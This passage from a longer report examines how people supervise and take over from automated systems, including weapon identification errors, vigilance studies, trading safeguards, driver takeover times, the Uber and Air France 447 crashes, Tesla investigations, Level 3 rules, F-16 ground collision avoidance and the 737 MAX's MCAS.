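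The Aegis display correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending towards them. Bode and Watts trace the mistake partly to a change of track number. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474, then automatically renumbered it 4131 and gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change, and no senior officer checked the altitude. The crew also took the airliner's failure to answer their warnings as hostile, although its pilot was probably not listening to the channels they used.

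USS Sides, a nearby frigate, received the same radar data through a link. Its captain did not fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. His specialists identified the aircraft's civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired.

Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of people overruling a machine that was right. But the Pentagon's investigation, as Bode and Watts quote it, concluded that Aegis could not determine aircraft types and left that to human judgement. The altitude data were sound, but the system displayed its tracks confusingly, and the crew had never used Aegis in combat.

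Officers on another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, made a similar decision in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. During a Houthi drone and missile attack they mistook an American F/A-18 for a cruise missile and shot it down. Its two crew members ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18.

The Navy released its findings on 4 December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), and they resemble those on the Tornado. The cruiser's IFF and data links had been failing, and the people on watch did not know the IFF was down. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Investigators blamed the commanding officer, but the Navy also found the IFF software fault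 on other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting such problems in Aegis.

Both cruisers had a human in the loop, so the mode of control alone does not explain these accidents. In the Tornado and Gettysburg cases, the person and the machine depended on the same faulty identification.

### Attention during long watches

After the 2003 shootings, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, when radar operators searching for submarines began to miss signals during long watches.

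In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which people watched for two hours as a pointer moved round a blank dial in small jumps. They had to press a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened a dozen times each half-hour. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse.

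Reliable automation can also make people less likely to notice its failures. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while software monitored the engine gauges. Participants caught about 80 per cent of the software's failures when its reliability varied, but only about a third when its reliability stayed constant. Participants whose only task was to watch the software caught nearly all of its failures, so the decline came from divided attention as well as trust.

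Neither experiment resembles an air battle, so their percentages do not apply to one. Poor vigilance also explains the Patriot shootings less well than Vane's question suggests. The crews noticed the symbols on their screens and acted on them promptly. But they were not in the habit of doubting those symbols, and in the Tornado case they lacked much of the information that would have justified doubt.

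Long supervision can weaken that habit. People who only watch a system lose practice in running it, and when something goes wrong they first have to work out what is happening. According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". Shorter watches help with tiredness but not with lost skill, and each new supervisor has to work out the situation for herself.

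### Whether practice has lowered the standard

Bode and Watts argue that decades of automatic air defence have made human control "meaningless" in two senses. Operators often cannot deliberate about a particular target, because the system is too fast and complex. And as designers automate more tasks, people come to accept a smaller role for operators as normal. The operator's remaining role is minimal but "impossibly complex", because she does little for hours and then has to judge within seconds whether a machine is wrong. Bode and Watts fear that this unspoken standard for human control will weaken any rule that governments agree on for newer weapons.

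The evidence for the first claim is good where time is short, since a six-second response leaves almost no room for judgement. However, six seconds is how fast a system can respond in automatic mode, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that they could not see the rules under which crews use it. They also acknowledge that no outsider knows how much control people had over the Buk launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. Their detailed cases are all disasters, and successful vetoes are rarely reported.

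Their claim that the standard is falling is harder to prove. It fits the Army's growing reliance on automatic mode after 1991, but not the Air Force's decision in 2003 to require permission for each launch. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, took a milder view in 2020. It argued that Phalanx and Iron Dome seem to remain under meaningful human control because they work within tight limits, target munitions instead of people and let a human override them. This argument is more convincing for a gun on a ship at sea than for Patriot, which was also supposed to be targeting munitions when it hit the Tornado and the F/A-18.

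Hawley agrees that it is often unreasonable to expect reliable supervision, but he still supports automatic mode against a mass missile attack, when operators who intervene too much could let missiles through. His position implies that commanders should use the mode only while such an attack is likely, which requires someone to notice when the danger has passed and switch back.

### Kill switches and circuit breakers in share trading

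Trading programs also act unless someone stops them, and they act faster than people can follow. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital started using new software to handle customers' orders. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had failed to copy the new software to one of eight servers, where an old function kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

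Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error. The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Staff had the power to intervene but did not know what was wrong. When they tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working, which set off the old function there too.

A kill switch cancels all of a trading firm's outstanding orders at once, so staff who know that something is wrong can act before they find the cause. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one. Staff may hesitate to press it because it cannot reverse completed trades and may leave the firm holding shares it meant to sell.

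Circuit breakers halt trading automatically, without waiting for a person to act. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and did so four times in March 2020. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a share-index future for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. A supervisor would hardly have noticed the problem in that time. Automatic halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 exchanges halted individual shares and funds 1,278 times, which made it harder for traders to value some of the funds.

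Air defence cannot simply copy this safeguard. Markets can usually stop trading for a few minutes with little harm, but a ship that pauses its defences during an attack may be hit. If a battery shut down whenever its radar showed something unusual, an enemy could disarm it by deliberately causing unusual radar readings.

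## Taking back control of cars and aircraft

A stock exchange can stop for a few minutes, but when the automation fails in a car on a motorway or an airliner at 35,000 feet, someone has to take over while the vehicle keeps moving. Herrmann notes that a driver who parks by hand judges the situation and corrects the steering or speed every 100 to 500 milliseconds. Taking over is harder than pressing a stop button because the person has to resume that cycle at once, often without having followed what led up to the problem.

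### Two kinds of takeover and the driving levels

The machine may sound an alarm because it has detected a fault or reached the edge of its operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and area its makers designed it for). If it doesn't, the person has to notice the danger herself.

The usual scale for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 (no automated driving) to Level 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). Two levels matter most for takeovers:

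- At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise throughout and step in whenever necessary, with or without an alarm.
- At Level 3 the car drives itself under set conditions. The driver may stop watching the road but has to take over when the car requests it. China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026) calls this "eyes-off, mind-on".

From Level 4 upward, as in a robotaxi without a driver, the car has to reach a safe state by itself.

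A car's automation level describes the driver's duty and is a poor guide to how capable the car is. In November 2026 Mercedes-Benz announced German approval for a system that assists the driver for the whole journey, according to CNA's *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving*. The system changes lanes, turns at junctions and stops at traffic lights, but it is only Level 2. The company's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, works in a much narrower range of situations, according to Auto.cz's *Mercedes-Benz získal v Německu povolení pro asistenta, který zvládá celou trasu* ("Mercedes-Benz gets approval in Germany for an assistant that handles the whole route"). A Level 2 driver may therefore have to supervise a car that handles nearly everything, and people are bad at such long, uneventful monitoring.

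### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate.

Automation also removes the practice those tasks require. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may be inexperienced by the time she has to take over. People usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge observed that plant operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

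Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. She recognised that a simulator cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen.

Automation can still reduce the number of accidents even if it makes each takeover riskier. Suppose that drivers face 100 dangerous situations and mishandle 10 per cent of them, causing ten accidents. If automation leaves only five such situations, but drivers who are out of practice mishandle 40 per cent of those, there are two accidents. The argument about lost practice is strongest against designs that rely on people to perform as well as they did before automation.

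### How long drivers need

Researchers usually measure takeover time as the time between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel or pressing the brake. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of the research, uses this definition.

In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues in Munich put about 30 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h while they did a visual task on a screen. An accident then blocked the lane, and an alarm gave them either five or seven seconds' warning. Drivers given five seconds intervened after about two seconds, while those given seven took three seconds or more. Drivers with less warning reacted faster but drove worse, braking more and checking the other lanes less, which suggests that a short takeover time can be a sign of haste.

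Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) studied how long drivers take to resume control when requested in the absence of an emergency. In a simulator at motorway speed, 26 drivers either watched the road or read a magazine, and took over when they felt ready. The median time was about 4.5 seconds for those watching and 6 seconds for those reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Designers who allow only the median time would give half of the drivers too little time.

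A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, by Bo Zhang and colleagues, found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take back control. They responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet. The figure is an average of group results, so it doesn't show how long the slowest drivers took.

Newer experiments still tend to use short warnings and participants who are alert. For *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), researchers at Delft University of Technology had people do a memory task in a simulated car at 100 km/h. The request to take over came seven seconds before the car would have reached a collision ahead, at a random time only 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began. Participants couldn't predict the exact moment, but they knew a request was coming, unlike a driver who has had none for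 three months.

A driver can also touch the wheel without understanding the traffic. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) therefore measured reaction time and driving quality separately from awareness of the situation and spare mental capacity, which it assessed using questionnaires and eye movements. Participants took over in nine scenarios that combined three traffic densities with three distracting tasks.

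Drivers seem to need much longer to understand the traffic around them. In a 2017 laboratory study, Zhenji Lu and colleagues showed 34 people clips of traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the positions and speeds of the other cars. Their memory of the positions stopped improving once the clips reached about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again.

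At 120 km/h a car travels 33.3 metres every second:

| Stage | Time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Mean first response across 129 studies (Zhang) | 2.7 s | 91 m |
| Median takeover, watching the road (Eriksson and Stanton) | 4.5 s | 150 m |
| Median takeover, reading (Eriksson and Stanton) | 6 s | 200 m |
| Grasping where the other cars are (Lu) | 7–12 s | 233–400 m |
| Slowest takeover (Eriksson and Stanton) | 25.7 s | 857 m |
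| Steady steering (Merat) | 35–40 s | 1,170–1,330 m |

At 120 km/h, a driver who gets seven seconds' warning of a stationary obstacle is 233 metres from it. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 69 of those metres to stop, so she has about 4.9 seconds before she must brake hard. If she took 6 seconds, the median for drivers who were reading in Eriksson and Stanton's study, she would hit the obstacle at about 87 km/h unless she steered round it. Most people would respond faster to a visible emergency than the study's drivers did to a non-urgent request. But a driver who reacts in time may still swerve into a car whose speed she has misjudged.

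### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and camera footage in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

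| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, then expects it to stay in the next lane | Looking down |
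| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency; holds back braking for one second, without an alarm | Looking down |
| About 1.0 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

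The software discarded its record of the woman's movement each time it reclassified her, so it kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or following the lane. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber deliberately included the one-second delay to prevent violent braking at false alarms, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

An alarm at the start of that second would hardly have helped her stop in time. At 44 mph, the car needed about 21 metres to stop, at the braking rate police calculated for that road. She would have had to brake about 1.1 seconds before impact, so an alarm at 1.2 seconds would have left her about a tenth of a second to react. To stop in time, she needed to see the woman earlier.

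The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator was looking down at the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but they found that her own phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

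Yet about 19 minutes before the crash, when the software sounded an alert that it was disengaging, she took manual control within three seconds. She managed the takeover that the software requested but failed at the one she had to initiate herself. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which would have given her little reason to expect a pedestrian that the car could not handle.

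Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might have interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, a car with this braking switched on avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, but it suggests that automatic braking would have been a better safeguard than the lone operator.

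### The loss of Air France 447

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 received an unmistakable signal that they had to take over. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, as AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) summarises, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes earlier. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, gives this sequence in its final report:

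- 2:10:05. The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat takes control, corrects a roll and pulls the nose up. A stall warning sounds twice, briefly.
- 2:10:16. The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds. The nose rises to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbs.
- 2:10:36. The airspeed on the left-hand display becomes valid again, after 29 seconds. The aircraft has lost about 50 knots.
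- 2:10:51. The stall warning sounds continuously. The flying pilot applies full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up.
- 2:11:37. The other co-pilot takes control, and the flying pilot takes it back almost immediately.
- 2:11:42. The captain returns. Moments later the stall warning stops after 54 seconds, because the speed readings have become invalid. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.
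- About 2:12:17. The flying pilot pushes the nose down. The speed readings become valid again, and the stall warning restarts.
- 2:14:28. The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea. Everyone on board died.

The pilots had 4 minutes 23 seconds before impact, but their takeover failed within the first minute. More time alone would not have been enough, because their understanding got worse as the situation changed. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. On this flight, lowering the nose brought the stall warning back, so the correct action seemed to cause the alarm.

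When the autopilot disconnected, the pilots needed to make only moderate corrections for roll, because the remaining flight controls would have kept the aircraft practically level. The BEA, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, attributes the excessive inputs to startle and emotional shock. It also thinks the flying pilot may have been misled by guidance bars on the display, which at times indicated that the nose should go up.

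This is close to what Bainbridge predicted. Pilots did not fly by hand at high altitude, and the BEA found that their training did not provide this practice either. The two co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning and prepared their response. The co-pilot who was flying had 2,936 flying hours and the other had 6,547, but supervising an autopilot had not given them practice in flying by hand at high altitude. The poor displays and the confused division of work between the pilots also mattered, so more manual flying alone might not have saved the aircraft.

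### Tesla's supervised driving

Tesla's two driver-assistance systems, the older Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are both Level 2. Drivers who use them have the same task as Uber's operator did, but without her three weeks of training.

Tesla's Autopilot originally checked whether drivers were paying attention mainly by sensing small forces on the steering wheel, which show that a hand is on the wheel but not where the driver is looking. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen these checks through a software update. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024 after linking the system to 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time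 to respond to. NHTSA then opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

Tesla now also uses a cabin camera to track the driver's eyes and head. This gives better evidence of attention than a hand on the wheel, though a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. Tesla has also used the camera to relax its demands on drivers. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the latest version of FSD would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although most American states ban texting at the wheel. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, rated the safeguards on 14 such systems from Tesla and other carmakers. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable.

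NHTSA is separately investigating whether FSD warns drivers early enough when sun glare, fog or dust obscures its cameras' view. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In several, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. The article reports nine incidents, one of them fatal, and six more under review. Tesla's analysis found that a later software update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

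In 2026 the regulator upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 cars, a step that typically precedes a recall (Electrek, *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*). In July it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), demanding more data on FSD's potential failure to alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond". A late alert is especially harmful if drivers have come to rely on alerts, even though Level 2 requires them to manage without them.

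NHTSA has also been investigating reports that cars using FSD ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. It had 62 complaints by December 2025, and many drivers in accidents said the car had given no warning before it behaved erratically, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. Both claims can be true, in which case a takeover depends entirely on the driver's vigilance.

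Courts have begun to divide responsibility for crashes between drivers and manufacturers. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he bent down to look for his dropped phone. The car went through a junction at 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee testified he had believed the car would brake for an obstacle, according to Mint's *Blow to Elon Musk as US court refuses to scrap $243 million*. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, as Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports. Tesla owed about $243 million, made up of $200 million in punitive damages and its share of the $129 million in compensation.

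Tesla blames the driver alone for the crash that led to a $243 million verdict against the company. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the case was before an appeals court in September, according to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). That month, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla had settled a case over a 2023 crash into a parked fire engine. A settlement does not establish whether the system, its marketing or the driver caused a crash.

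A driver can also cause a crash by overriding the system. The NTSB found that the driver of a Tesla that crashed into a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Crash reports that list only that the system was engaged cannot distinguish such cases from software failures. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal crashes in which a Tesla system was listed as engaged, using heavily redacted federal records. These counts also exclude crashes that the software or an attentive driver prevented, so they cannot show whether supervised driving is safer than ordinary driving.

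Regulators have acted against names that encourage drivers to stop watching the road. In April 2025 China banned terms such as "autonomous driving" for Level 2 cars after fatal crashes in which drivers had relied too much on the systems, according to The Nation Thailand's *China pilots L3 vehicles on roads* (2025). In Europe, Tesla renamed FSD (Full Self-Driving) "Tesla Assisted Driving" in October 2026 after the German transport ministry objected that the old name was misleading, Auto.cz reports. The Dutch regulator had provisionally approved the system in April, and several other countries accepted that approval, but Germany had not by late November.

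### Level 3 cars and the ten-second rule

United Nations Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, sets the rules for Level 3 cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane. Many countries apply it, including those of the European Union, but the United States does not. The regulation originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from 2023.

The regulation calls the car's request a transition demand. The sequence is as follows:

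1. The car detects that it will soon leave its permitted conditions, or that something unexpected has happened, and alerts the driver.
2. It keeps driving while it waits for her to take over.
3. After no more than four seconds without a response, it intensifies the warning.
4. If she still has not responded, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first alert. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, usually in its lane.

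The car may begin to stop sooner after a severe fault. If a collision is imminent, it has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

At 120 km/h the car covers 333 metres in those ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the normal maximum for this manoeuvre, it needs another 139 metres and stops 472 metres after the first alert. Most drivers in the experiments touched the controls within ten seconds, but the slowest took longer, and Lu's participants needed longer to judge the speed of other cars. The fallback covers drivers who never respond, but it gives less protection when a driver grabs the wheel after three seconds without understanding the traffic, because the car then returns control to her.

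Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous because the driver behind may not expect it. Still, the rule avoids an abrupt handover like the one on Flight 447, where the autopilot disconnected before the pilots were ready to take over.

The car also has to check that its driver is available. It monitors whether she is in her seat with her belt fastened and looks for signs that she is awake, such as eye movements. If it cannot confirm that she is available, it warns her and then issues a transition demand. She may watch a film on the car's own screen where national law allows it, but she may not sleep.

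Few cars use the full range of speeds. Automotive World's *Mercedes-Benz upgrades ADAS for the 2026 S-Class* reported in 2025 that Mercedes had raised Drive Pilot's limit from 60 to 95 km/h, but only in Germany. China approved its first two Level 3 models for public roads on 15 December 2025, with limits of 80 km/h in Beijing and 50 km/h in Chongqing. Drivers of these models may look away briefly but may not close their eyes for long, unfasten their belts or leave the seat, according to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*.

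Level 3 also changes who is responsible for a crash. Under Chinese rules adopted in June 2025, the carmaker bears the main responsibility while the system is driving, and the driver is liable only if she fails to respond to a request to take over, according to City News Service's *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats*. The details remain unsettled, and the carmaker keeps the logs that would show when the request came. A driver who had one second's warning would need those logs to prove she had no reasonable chance to respond.

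## Machines that overrule their operators

A takeover moves control from the machine to a person. Some safety systems do the reverse, taking control from a person who is making a mistake or has stopped responding, such as a fighter pilot who has fainted and can't respond to an alarm.

### How the F-16 avoids the ground

A pilot can lose consciousness when a tight turn at high speed drains blood from her head, or she can lose track of which way is up. In either case she may fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to US Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. With the Air Force and NASA, the company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service in 2014.

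Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how it works:

1. The navigation system places the aircraft over a digital map of the terrain.
2. Software projects the flight path and compares it with the ground ahead, allowing for errors in the map, the sensors and its own model of the recovery.
3. If the path meets the ground, the software waits until almost the last moment at which the aircraft can still recover.
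4. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.
5. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

To find out how long the software should wait before intervening, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. The results showed that pilots would consider a recovery a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

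This limit helps to explain why warnings alone had not worked. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres a second loses 177 metres of height every second, and a 5g pull-up takes about 450 metres, ignoring the time needed to roll. Pilots would therefore consider a recovery unnecessary above about 715 metres. But a pilot who needed 2.7 seconds to respond, the average for drivers in takeover experiments, would need a warning at about 930 metres. A warning early enough to help would often seem needless, and Niedober and colleagues report that pilots switched off systems that gave too many needless warnings.

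*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the system's designers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second and avoiding a collision third. They accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes so that it would not interfere with good pilots. It was designed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past, but this figure is a target rather than a success rate measured in service.

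### Cancelling a recovery

Pilots can cancel the recovery. The test team first let pilots override the system freely with the stick, but even a slight push in the wrong direction was dangerous. A 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet, according to Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer quoted in a safety database kept by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. The team therefore blocked pilots' roll and yaw commands during a recovery but let them pull up harder. They could still cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch on the stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. Skoog was describing the test aircraft, but Lockheed Martin confirms that the system in service also has a pilot override.

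Pilots can also switch the whole system off, so it protects them only if they accept it. Most seem to accept it. In the surveys that Niedober and colleagues report, 65 per cent of test pilots and 80 per cent of engineers chose level 7 on the ten-level scale, at which the computer acts without waiting and always reports afterwards. The groups were small, with 15 engineers and a similar number of pilots, and they had worked on the system.

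### The number of pilots saved

The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said in December 2026 that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) ("Israeli F-16s to get an American system for avoiding collisions with the ground"). The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft and is probably older. Lockheed Martin and the laboratory both helped to develop the system and have an interest in its success. But the count is more credible because the system triggers so late that a pilot who hasn't pulled up by then would probably have crashed.

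The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that testing produced 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 evaluated flights without a failure. If the recoveries were independent, the true failure rate under the same conditions could still be as high as about 1 in 560.

Auto GCAS can still fail to act, because it relies on data from the aircraft's mission computer. On 6 January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V that did not yet have the system crashed into the sea. A former instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) ("What is the F-16's life-saving ground collision avoidance system?") warned against blaming the crash on its absence. The system would not have worked if the mission computer had failed.

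Pilots may also take more risks because they have Auto-GCAS. Two arrows on the pilot's display move together as a recovery approaches, which helps her anticipate it. Lyons and colleagues worry that she could also use them to judge how low she can fly. Interviews with operational pilots in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) suggested that the arrows could change how pilots fly, although they generally trusted the system about as much as was warranted.

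### Emergency braking and flight-envelope protection

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to measure the distance to an obstacle and how fast the car is approaching it. The car usually warns the driver first and brakes hard if she does not respond. Under the United Nations regulation on these systems, she must be able to interrupt the braking, for example by pressing the accelerator fully.

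Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2017) compared American cars with and without these systems. Warnings alone reduced the rate of running into the vehicle ahead by 27 per cent, and warnings with automatic braking reduced it by 50 per cent. Drivers who chose the optional equipment may have been more careful than others, but this is less likely to explain the difference between the two systems.

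The main risk of automatic emergency braking is that the car brakes for no reason. In 2024 the US road-safety regulator upgraded an investigation into nearly three million Hondas after drivers reported sudden braking with nothing in the way. False braking usually just startles the driver and slows the car, but it can cause a crash if another car is close behind.

Flight-envelope protection continuously keeps an aircraft within the speeds and angles at which it can fly safely. In normal operation, the computers on an Airbus A320 prevent the wing from meeting the air at an angle steep enough to stall, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. On a Boeing 777, the controls resist, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed the limit.

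The Airbus approach depends heavily on its sensors. Three of them measure this angle, the angle of attack, so that the computers can reject a single faulty one. In November 2014, ice blocked two of the three in the same way on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao. Their readings agreed, so the computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct. The protection then pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. After consulting the airline's engineers, the crew switched off the units supplying the wrong data.

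### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

Garmin Autoland replaces the pilot for the rest of the flight. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. It then chooses an airport, plans a route around terrain and bad weather, radios air traffic control and lands the aircraft, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (2026).

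Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The pressure loss automatically triggered the emergency systems, and the aircraft flew itself to an airport near Denver and landed, according to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025).

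Autoland's automated radio message announced "pilot incapacitation", although neither pilot was incapacitated. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that, according to the operator, the crew could have cancelled Autoland but deliberately left it on. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the aircraft had lost pressure. Autoland is also "all-or-nothing", so they could not take over only part of the flying. The US aviation regulator said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

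More than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland by October 2026, but it had only one recorded use in an emergency, according to Daleo's *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (2026). One successful landing would not be surprising even if the system failed a third of the time, so certification tests are much better evidence of its reliability.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise at high angles of attack. To counter this, the company added software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. Boeing left the system out of the pilots' manuals.

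On 29 October 2018, MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 was using a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time. Whenever the pilots corrected it with the trim switches, it started again five seconds later. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

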